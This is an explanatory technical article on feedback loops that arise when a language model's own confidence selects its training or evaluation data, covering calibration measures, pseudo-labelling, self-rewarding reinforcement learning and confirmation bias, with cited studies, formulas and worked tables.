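# Feedback loops when a model's own confidence selects its training or evaluation data

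## What model confidence is and how it comes to choose data

A language model's confidence in an answer is a number that represents the chance that the answer is correct. Researchers long used these numbers mainly to describe a model after the fact. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), traces how the numbers came to be used to control a system while it runs. Many pipelines now use confidence to choose which of a model's answers go into its next training set, which items people label, and which answers nobody checks.

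A feedback loop arises when a model's confidence determines which data are selected, those data change the model, and the changed model's confidence determines the next selection. A round is one pass of answering, selecting, and then retraining or re-evaluating. If a model is most confident on certain kinds of mistake, the selected data contain too many of those mistakes, and the next model may repeat them with even more confidence. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they measure different things and call them all confidence.

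### Three ways to score one answer

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts methods for measuring a model's confidence into three families, based on probabilities, on consistency between repeated answers, and on what the model writes about itself. The third family gives stated confidence, which is a number or phrase in the output text, such as "I am 80% sure". The first two give computed confidence, which is calculated from the model's behaviour.

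In an invented example, a user asks which river runs through Baghdad, and the model answers "Euphrates" (the correct answer is the Tigris). The prompt also asks for a probability, and the model writes 90%, which is its stated confidence.

To get a token-probability score, one looks at how the model produced the word. Language models write in tokens, which are pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability that depends on all the text before it. Say "Euph" had probability 0.70 and "rates", once "Euph" was there, 0.99. The simplest rule, which *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) sets out, multiplies them:

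$$\text{confidence} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ is any reasoning the model wrote first, and $a_1,\dots,a_L$ are the tokens of the answer. The product of the token probabilities is 0.69. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. This gives the same answer a score of 0.83.

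An agreement score is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. To compute it, one asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling. If six of ten answers are the Euphrates and four are the Tigris, the score is 0.6.

A selector is the model together with the rule that decides which items to keep, label or drop. If the rule is "keep anything at 0.8 or above", the selector keeps this wrong answer when it uses stated confidence or the geometric mean, and drops it when it uses the product or agreement.

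None of these numbers is guaranteed to equal the probability that an answer is right. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that answer tokens can be very likely simply because they follow from a wrong line of reasoning. Token scores also depend on the surrounding prompt. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, keeping every answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had produced the answer. The confidence a model states also changes with the wording of the request.

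P(True) is the probability a model gives to the word "True" when a second prompt asks whether its answer is correct. It is computed confidence when read from the model's output probabilities. Some studies instead have the model write the number out, which makes it stated confidence, even though the name suggests a computed probability.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if about a fraction $p$ of the answers given confidence $p$ are correct. It discriminates if correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

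The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. In the form that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*:

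$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Zero is perfect.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with ties counting as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

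The two measures can give completely different results. The first two rows below are constructed examples of a model that gets six out of ten answers right. The other two come from *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), which scored the model DeepSeek Flash's answers to the same 99 trivia questions in several ways.

| Confidence score | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
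|---|---|---|
| Constructed: 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Constructed: 0.95 on right answers, 0.85 on wrong ones | 0.37 | 1 |
| Meyer and colleagues: agreement with three further samples | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| Meyer and colleagues: stated confidence from a second prompt | 0.133 | 0.920 |

DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors on these questions, so the AUROC values are rough. Nor can we generalise from this model that agreement is well calibrated and stated confidence ranks answers well. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the reverse in the open Qwen2.5 models. On 842 questions, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068 for agreement), while agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far a score separates answers that tend to be right from those that tend to be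 wrong. The models got 28% of these questions right, and after calibration their stated confidence was close to 28% for most questions, which kept its ECE low but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Much miscalibration has a cheap repair. Before a model's raw scores $z_i$ for the possible outputs become probabilities, one can divide them all by a single number $T$, the temperature:

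$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and makes the model less confident overall, while a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that answered 57% of 600 multiple-choice questions correctly with an average computed confidence of 96%. Its ECE was 0.391. They fitted a temperature of about 10.5 on half of the questions, and ECE on the other half fell to 0.074. A temperature generally cannot fix a bad ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling that preserves the order does not change it.

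A selector that keeps every answer with confidence above 0.9 depends heavily on temperature, since an overconfident model will pass nearly all its answers. A selector that keeps the most confident half depends only on how the answers are ranked. Even then, AUROC is only a rough guide to the precision of the selected set, which is the share of kept answers that are correct, because AUROC weighs all pairs of answers equally, while precision depends on which answers rank at the top.

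Zhang and colleagues report that confidence scores with good calibration across a whole dataset are often bad at distinguishing right from wrong answers to a single question. A score can do well across the dataset by giving hard questions low confidence and easy ones high confidence, without helping to choose between two attempts at the same problem.

### Where confidence does the selecting

The oldest use of model confidence to choose data is self-training, which goes back to the 1960s. *Regurgitative Training* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps as training a classifier on the available labelled data, running it on unlabelled data, adding its most confident predictions to the training set as if they were correct, and retraining. These added predictions are called pseudo-labels. The method's success depends on the confidence estimate. This is easy to obtain for a classifier,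 which outputs a probability for each class, whereas a language model's answer spans many tokens and has no single obvious score.

Reinforcement learning allows a softer version. Instead of keeping some answers and discarding others, the developer rewards the model for answers that have high probability or that match the majority of its own samples. This is an intrinsic reward, and it needs no answer key. It is easy to confuse with rewards that train a model to state its confidence accurately. RLCR, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues study, uses

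$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81 and a right one 0.99. That works because somebody supplies $z$. An intrinsic reward has no such term, so a confident mistake earns as much as a confident truth.

Labelling pipelines tend to select low-confidence items instead. The model labels everything, and its confidence determines which items go to a human, an approach that *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls the dominant way of combining people and language models. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tests a simple version in which people label the items with the lowest stated confidence. *CrowdAgent* (2025) uses high-confidence items as worked examples in the model's prompt and sends low-confidence ones to annotators, partly to stop errors from accumulating.

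*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that model labels cut human labelling work at TikTok by 27% to 85%, depending on the type of content, with no loss of label quality. In the most accurate setup, a classifier decides the videos to which it gives a very high or very low probability and passes the rest to a slower system that can consult precedents and zoom in on frames.

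A pipeline that sends doubtful items to humans usually accepts the model's confident labels unchecked. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) describes a scheme in which GPT-3.5 replaces annotators wherever its stated confidence passes a threshold. How many wrong labels such pipelines let through depends heavily on the model and the task. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured agreement among 50 sampled answers per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 (2025) reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

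Model confidence can also affect which questions stay in a test set. An evaluator may take low confidence as a sign that a question is ambiguous and drop it. Some of those questions will be ambiguous, but others are just hard. Suppose a model gets 90% of 80 confident items right and 30% of 20 unconfident ones. Its accuracy is 78%, and dropping the 20 raises it to 90% without any change in the model. Ghosh and colleagues note that some earlier studies filter by accuracy instead of confidence, dropping whole combinations of model and task whose accuracy falls outside a chosen range. Ghosh and colleagues kept all 30 of their own combinations.

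### When a biased selection becomes a loop

The inflated 90% in that example is a selection bias, and it happens once. Run the same evaluation again and it gives the same wrong number. For the error to feed on itself, three conditions have to hold together:

- The selection depends on the model. A random half of the answers would not qualify.
- The selected set changes the model, or changes a decision about the model, such as which version to keep.
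- The changed model, or a rule that changed with it, makes the next selection.

One arm of the experiment by Sumit and colleagues meets all three. The model answers 3,000 questions, the researchers fine-tune it on the more confident half of its answers, and the fine-tuned model answers the same questions in the next round. The standard arm uses all the answers for training. It is recursive and can change the model's confidence, but nothing selects among the answers, so its results alone do not show what confidence selection does.

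In the TikTok system that Chen and colleagues describe, by contrast, a large offline classifier produces training labels for the smaller models that moderate the platform. Mistakes in the labels pass to the smaller models, but those models don't affect what the classifier labels next. A feedback loop would form if the company retrained the classifier on labels that the classifier itself had accepted.

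A feedback loop can form even when the selected data is used only for evaluation. For example, a team might have people label the items on which the current model is unsure, then use the candidate model that scores best on those items to select the next batch. Each batch then affects which model selects the next one.

A feedback loop does not necessarily make things worse. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the updated model writes and verifies the next round's problems. The paper argues that a stronger model verifies more reliably, so fewer incorrect samples reach training. This argument is sound if verification does improve, but if verification gets worse, the same loop lets more errors through each round.

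In the trivia study, all three extra samples agreed with four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers. A rule that keeps unanimous answers would turn those four into pseudo-labels. Fine-tuning on the kept answers might reinforce the four mistakes, or the much larger number of correct answers in the set might outweigh them.

Researchers hold three broad views of selecting data by confidence. The first is that confidence is a usable filter, because confident answers are correct more often than the rest and a model can improve on such data even if it contains some errors. The second is that confident selection reinforces the model's errors, because the mistakes that pass the filter are the ones the model makes consistently, and training on them makes the next filter worse. The third is that selection by confidence is a sampling design like any other, and a statistician can correct its bias as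 long as every item has a known, non-zero chance of being chosen for labelling (its inclusion probability). *Large Language Model Hacking* includes a scheme close to this, which samples items in proportion to their predicted error and mixes in 10% at random.

The first two positions disagree factually about whether confidence stays informative once a model has trained on its own selections, and whether errors compound over the rounds or stay as they are. Sumit and colleagues cite a proof that filtering by internal confidence prevents model collapse, the loss of diversity and eventually quality in models trained repeatedly on model output. They also cite work in which selection from biased data speeds up collapse. The third position is compatible with either side's answers. It depends on whether the bias can be measured and removed with an acceptable number of labels, and whether that still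 works after the selected data have changed the model.

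## The case for keeping what the model is confident about

The argument for confidence filtering rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of its answers right, and a selector keeps a share $k_+$ of the right answers and a share $k_-$ of the wrong ones. If $q$ is the precision of the selected set, then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{k_+}{k_-}$$

Selection multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $k_+/k_-$, where $k_+$ and $k_-$ are the fractions of right and wrong answers that pass. If right answers pass more often than wrong ones, the selected set is more accurate than the model that produced it. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated for this to work, as long as right answers tend to rank above wrong ones.

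The ratio $k_+/k_-$ can be large. Before any self-training, the Qwen3-1.7B model that Sumit and colleagues used answered 57.3% of its 600 test questions correctly. It got 86.7% right among the fifth of the questions with the highest computed confidence. That fifth contained about 30% of all the right answers and 6% of the wrong ones, so the ratio was nearly 5, even though the model was badly overconfident.

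A cleaner training set is not enough to improve the model, because the model already gives these answers. Sumit and colleagues point out that training a model on exact, unfiltered samples of its own output changes nothing on average, because the expected gradient is zero. Any systematic improvement must therefore come from the selection, by extending what the model does reliably in some places to places where it is unreliable. This can happen between questions, if practice on sure answers helps with unsure ones, or between several attempts at the same question. For example, a model that solves a problem in six attempts out of ten can learn from the six correct ones.

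### Self-training, pseudo-labels and fixed thresholds

Henry Scudder analysed a version of this idea in 1965, for pattern-recognition machines that learn from their own decisions without labels from a teacher. Dong-Hyun Lee applied it to deep neural networks in 2013 and called it "pseudo-label". He trained the network to treat its most probable class for each unlabelled image as the true one. Lee used no confidence cutoff, but he gave the pseudo-labels little weight early in training, when the network was still inaccurate, and gradually raised it.

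Lee justified the method by assuming that classes form dense clusters with few examples in between. A classifier's confidence is usually low near the boundary between classes and high far from it. Training on pseudo-labels makes the classifier more confident on the unlabelled examples, which pushes the boundary away from them and into the sparse regions. If the assumption holds, the boundary ends up where it should be. But if two classes overlap, or a whole cluster starts on the wrong side of the boundary, the same training makes the classifier more confident in its mistakes.

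FixMatch, which Kihyuk Sohn and colleagues at Google published in 2020, added a fixed confidence threshold. The network classifies a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, such as one that is flipped or shifted. If the top class has a probability of at least 0.95, the network trains on a heavily distorted copy of the same image with that class as the label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labelled images and 88.61% with 40, or four per class.

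The distortion makes the pseudo-label useful because the network is confident about the easy copy of an image and learns to give the same answer on the heavily distorted copy. FixMatch is also a feedback loop, since the network being trained chooses its own pseudo-labels, and more images pass the threshold as it becomes more confident. It works very well on CIFAR-10. However, FixMatch also trains on correctly labelled images at every step, which keeps correcting the network if it drifts. Many of the language-model loops in this literature have no correct labels to train on.

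It is also less clear what the clusters would be for a language model. The nearest equivalent is probably the assumption that sound reasoning leads to one answer while mistakes lead to many different ones, so agreement between samples suggests that an answer is correct. This assumption fails for any mistake the model makes consistently.

### A proof that filtering can prevent collapse

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the main theoretical support for this view in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*. They first show that recursive training makes errors grow exponentially unless the training data include enough real examples. They then add a filter called self-verification, in which the model keeps or discards its own outputs according to an internal confidence score, without any check against the truth. They derive finite-sample error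 bounds for this procedure, which limit the error for a given number of training examples. The bounds show that filtering alone can prevent collapse, even when all of the training data are synthetic. An extension to language models identifies the conditions under which recursive training stays stable, so the guarantee does not cover every combination of model and threshold.

In the set-up Sumit and colleagues describe, the fixed base model scores several candidate answers per prompt, and only the model that writes the answers changes from round to round. This limits how far the theorem applies to feedback loops.

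Suppose the base model scores the right answer to a question slightly above a wrong one, but a round of training on a finite sample happens to reverse that order in the new model. If the new model scores the next round's candidates, the wrong answer will be selected and trained on again. The base model still scores the right answer higher, so using it as the scorer counteracts the error as long as the right answer is among the candidates. A fixed scorer therefore prevents chance errors in one round from changing the standard for the next, but it can't correct mistakes that the base model itself scores higher than the right answer.

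A pipeline that uses the latest model as its selector lacks this protection, and the theorem is weak evidence for such a pipeline. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that even filtering by a verifier outside the loop has limits. It helps at first, but any unreliability in the verifier eventually stalls or reverses the improvement.

There is a separate theorem for the case where the scorer does change. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a model $\pi_t$ whose reward in round $t$ is its own log-probability for a response, $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. This is an intrinsic reward based on computed confidence. The next model should earn a high reward without moving too far from the current one:

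$$\pi_{t+1} \in \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_t(y \mid x)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\Bigr]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and a larger $\beta$ allows larger moves. If training finds the exact optimum, this objective has a simple solution:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+\beta}$$

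Each round raises every probability to a power and rescales, so the most likely answer gains at the expense of the others. For the earlier question about the river through Baghdad, a model might give the Euphrates 60% and the Tigris 40%. With $\beta = 1$, the Euphrates rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96% over three rounds.

In practice training sees only $n$ examples per round and can miss the optimum. The theorem describes the starting model by the average of one over the probability of its own top response,

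$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

which is large when the model spreads its probability over many responses. For a single round, Fu and colleagues construct a hard case in which the failure rate of any such method is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from. Over many rounds, the influence of a poor start shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The assumptions are that the class of models contains the optimum of the objective, that the top response never falls below some minimum probability, and that it always keeps some minimum lead over the runner-up.

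Failure here means that the model gives its own top response a probability of one half or less. This definition does not depend on whether the response is correct, so the model that is wrongly 96% sure of the Euphrates counts as a success. The theorem does explain why self-rewarding loops can become stable. Whether they converge on correct answers depends on how often the first model's most probable answer is right.

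### Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, test the idea on real models. Their method, RLSF, compares several attempts at the same question, and a frozen copy of the model does the scoring. It has five steps:

1. The frozen model reads a question. The ten most probable first tokens each start a separate response, and the model continues each one by always taking the most likely next token (greedy decoding). Some of the ten responses reason step by step and others jump to an answer.
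2. To find the final answer in a response, the researchers append "So the answer is", let the model complete the phrase, and look for the completion in the original text.
3. They score the answer by the gap between the most likely and second most likely token, averaged over the $M$ tokens of the answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}\bigr)$$

4. They rank the ten responses by this score and turn the ranking into pairs, in which the more confident response counts as the preferred one.
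5. They train on the pairs in one of two ways. The first fits a reward model, which learns to predict the preferences, and then optimises the language model against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The second, DPO, fits the language model to the pairs directly.

The score in step 3 is computed confidence. The researchers use the gap between a token's probability and the runner-up's because the token's probability alone doesn't show how close the runner-up is. If the two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35, the model barely favors the first token.

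A model's confidence is an informative but far from perfect way to rank its attempts at the same question. A direct test, which involves no training, is to pick the most confident of the ten responses. When van Niekerk and colleagues did this, accuracy rose in six of eight combinations of model and test and fell slightly in the other two. For a Qwen2.5 7B model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it rose from 53.7% to 58.5%.

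RLSF is meant to build that gain into the model, so that a single greedy response is enough. The table gives results for greedy responses before and after training.

| Model and test | Accuracy before (%) | With PPO | With DPO | ECE before | With PPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4 | 78.1 | 71.6 | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7 | 58.6 | 50.7 | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
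| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |

With PPO, accuracy improved clearly in three or four of the six cases, and ECE fell in four. This is good evidence that a model can learn something from its own confidence without an answer key. With DPO, which used the same kind of ranking, accuracy fell in four cases and ECE rose in five. The training method evidently mattered at least as much as the ranking, since an informative ranking alone did not ensure improvement.

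van Niekerk and colleagues present RLSF as a method that improves calibration, and I would expect most readers to take this as a reduction in overconfidence.

The largest improvement in the table came from correcting Gemma's underconfidence on ARC Easy. A model that gets 97% of the questions right can be overconfident by at most 3 points on average, so most of Gemma's initial ECE of 0.161 must have come from underconfidence. Training that rewards confidence reduced this error by making the model more confident. If all of Phi-2's miscalibration was overconfidence, its average confidence stayed at about 80%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because the model was right more often.

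The paper does include a single chosen example in which a model became less confident in a wrong answer after RLSF. When asked what one gains by thinking hard about a new subject, the model chose "fatigue" over "knowledge" both before and after RLSF, but its probability for "fatigue" fell from 0.993 to 0.712.

The two RLSF reward models, trained on the confidence ranking, picked the preferred response 76% and 81% of the time on pairs of maths responses in RewardBench, a test built on human preferences. Guessing gives 50%, and URM, a reward model trained on human preference data, scored 97%. Yet in all four maths comparisons, PPO gave higher accuracy and lower ECE with the RLSF reward model than with URM. This may be because a reward derived from the model's own answers to a task fits that task better than a general one.

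In all of these results, the frozen model ranks its responses once and the trained model never ranks anything, so RLSF as tested is not a feedback loop. Van Niekerk and colleagues suggest repeated rounds as future work. They also warn that RLSF may reinforce errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge, and that an unconstrained loop could drift over many iterations towards confident but misguided reasoning.

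### Reinforcement learning via self-confidence

RLSC, the method of Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, drops the ranking and rewards computed confidence directly. It starts from majority voting among sampled answers. Training a model towards the majority makes its samples agree more often, and the probability that two independent samples are identical is

$$F(p_\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)^2$$

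Reinforcement Learning via Self-Confidence (RLSC) trains a model to maximise its confidence in its own responses, which is largest when one response has all the probability. For each question, RLSC samples 16 responses and raises the probability of each in proportion to its current probability.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for only 10 or 20 steps on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva Math. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model gained 2.7 points, while a 1.5B model lost 3.4.

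These gains are large for so little training, and they may not all be gains in mathematical ability. Li and colleagues note that the original model often fails to function properly under their direct evaluation, so part of the improvement may come from producing usable responses. The rise on AIME 2024, from 13.3% to 26.7%, was measured on the same problems used for training, although the training used no answers. The results cover accuracy but not calibration. Longer runs with intrinsic rewards have sometimes ended in collapse.

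### What has to be true

Filtering by confidence improves the data only if it keeps correct answers at a higher rate ($k_+$) than incorrect ones ($k_-$). A good AUROC on a general benchmark does not guarantee this, because $k_+/k_-$ can be 5 on trivia and close to 1 on the questions in a particular pipeline. At a ratio of 1, the selected set is no more accurate than a random one, and below 1 it is less accurate.

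Training must also correct more errors than it creates. If a round of training fixes a share $f$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $l$ of the right ones, accuracy becomes

$$a' = a + f(1-a) - l\,a$$

A model that is right 60% of the time and loses 5% of its right answers has to fix 7.5% of its wrong ones to break even. RLSF with PPO fixed enough to at least break even in most cases, while RLSF with DPO fell short in most.

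Over several rounds, the filter must also keep favouring right answers over wrong ones, which accuracy does not measure. Training can make the model more confident in a mistake it was already making, which critics call confirmation bias. The answer is still wrong, so $a$ stays the same, but the mistake is now more likely to pass the next filter. If this happens faster for wrong answers than for right ones, $k_+/k_-$ falls and the next selected set contains more errors. Sumit and colleagues found that training on the confident half of a model's answers left it more overconfident than training on a random half. They ran each version of that comparison with only one selection rule and treat the result as a warning.

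## The case that confident selection confirms the model's errors

Training on a confident mistake tends to make a model more confident in it, so the mistake passes the next filter more easily. The model often has low confidence in the answers that might have corrected it, so they never enter the training set. If a model answers "Euphrates" six times out of ten and "Tigris", the correct answer, four times, a rule that trains on the majority answer will usually discard "Tigris".

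An invented example shows how errors can build up. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The selector keeps 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Training then makes the model more confident overall, so more answers pass the threshold. Suppose the model's answers never change, and each later round keeps all earlier selections and adds 40% of the remaining right answers and 20% of the remaining wrong ones.

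| Round | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Precision of the selected set | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 50 | 90.0% | 70% |
| 2 | 550 | 100 | 84.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 610 | 140 | 81.3% | 70% |

Precision falls even though the selector picks a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones in every round. Round 1 takes most of the right answers and leaves 250 right and 250 wrong, so the 150 answers added in round 2 are only two-thirds right. If the rounds continue, nearly every answer is eventually selected and precision approaches 70%, the same as with no filter. A developer tracking accuracy would not notice the problem, and average confidence would seem to show steady improvement.

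Falling precision alone does not prove that training strengthened the mistakes, because lowering the threshold on the original model would also produce a larger, less accurate set. A better test is to compare the 750 answers in the round-3 set with the 750 in which the original model was most confident. If the round-3 set contains more errors, training has made the ranking worse. Always keeping only the top 500 answers would avoid the drop in precision that comes from a larger set, but the 50 mistakes from round 1 would probably remain because the model has trained on them.

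### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

Image classification researchers met this problem before language models began to label their own data. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels "confirmation bias". They trained a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10 with either 500 or 4,000 labelled images. After a short warm-up on those images, the network also trained on the unlabelled ones, using its own class probabilities as labels, and replaced these labels with new predictions after every pass through the data.

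This set-up has no confidence threshold and uses every unlabelled image. The model's confidence only determines how strongly a pseudo-label favours one class. The experiment therefore tests whether a model confirms its own errors, not how filtering by confidence affects them.

Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixup, discourages extreme confidence by training the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. For example, a blend of 70% cat and 30% truck is labelled "70% cat, 30% truck". The second puts at least 16 labelled images in each training batch of 100, which would otherwise contain about one when only 500 images are labelled. The table gives the error on held-out validation images.

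| Method | Error with 500 labels (%) | Error with 4,000 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| With 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 |

A network trained on only the 500 labels had a test error of 43.64%, so plain pseudo-labelling probably did worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. This comparison is loose because the two figures come from different images and slightly different training settings. With 4,000 labels, the error was lower with pseudo-labels (11.40%) than without them (19.26%). Whether the loop helped seems to have depended on how good the network was when it started labelling.

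Arazo and colleagues also tracked the network's certainty on the images it got wrong. That certainty rose sharply during training, and both remedies reduced it. This is the study's most direct evidence for the mechanism, since error rates alone don't show whether a network is stuck or growing surer of its mistakes.

The remedies worked less well on a different network, a Wide ResNet, which still had an error of 29.50% with 500 labels and both remedies. It fitted the incorrect pseudo-labels without properly learning the labelled images, and needed two further kinds of regularisation to bring the error down to 10.94%. Still, much of the remedies' benefit came from a small, steady supply of correct labels.

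### Why a majority vote keeps its first answer

For language models, the mechanism has a simple formula. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive it for a reward of 1 for every sample that matches the majority answer and 0 for the rest. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally come from an answer key or a program.) Let $p$ be the model's probability of giving the majority answer and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best response to this reward is a model with

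$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\lambda}}{p\,e^{1/\lambda} + (1-p)}$$

Each round multiplies the odds on the majority answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, the probability of answering "the Euphrates" rises from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Actual training moves the probability in the same direction, but only part of this distance per round. The formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

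He and colleagues checked this by training the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions, one problem at a time for 100 passes each. The reward was computed confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the response. On 22 of the problems, the model only became surer of its initial answer, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

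*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a majority vote can produce a wrong label. The sampled majority may differ from the model's most probable answer by chance, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Or the most probable answer may itself be wrong, in which case drawing more samples makes the wrong label more certain. If a model gives the correct answer, the Tigris, a probability of 40% and the Euphrates 60%, a vote among 11 samples is right about 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples about 2%. Wang and colleagues add that one generally can't identify questions where the most probable answer is wrong without outside supervision, because a decisive wrong majority has the same vote count as a decisive right one.

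*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, so the loop is least reliable where a developer most wants improvement. Confident errors also occur on easy questions. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, a second model made eight errors, and for two of them all of its extra samples gave the same wrong answer.

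### Three measures of a biased reward

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, break the problem into three quantities that one can measure and change separately. Suppose the model gives $G$ answers to a question. Let $r_i$ be the reward that answer $i$ receives in training and $r_i^\star$ the reward it should receive, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward noise is the average gap between them:

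$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^\star|$$

The coupling between the model and its reward compares $r_i$ with $\tilde r_i$, the reward that the model would assign from its own answers alone:

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

Coupling is 1 when the model is the only source of its reward, and it falls when other models contribute to the reward.

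The skew measures whether the errors give too much reward or too little. Under-reward, $\mathrm{FN}$, is the average amount by which rewards fall short of the correct ones, and over-reward, $\mathrm{FP}$, is the average amount by which they exceed them. If $p_t$ is the share of right answers, then

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}} - \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The subtracted term is the ratio expected if the errors affected right and wrong answers equally often. A negative value means a drift towards over-reward.

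In an invented example, a model answers the same question ten times. Six samples share one wrong answer, three are right and one gives a different wrong answer. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to each of the six and 0 to the others. A frequency reward gives each answer its share of the votes. The last two columns show the rewards after GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, has subtracted the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation. Positive values make an answer more likely, and negative values make it less likely.

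| Answer | Samples | Correct reward | Majority vote | Frequency | Majority vote in GRPO | Frequency in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wrong answer | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.82 | +0.78 |
| Right answer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.22 | −0.89 |
| Other wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.22 | −2.00 |

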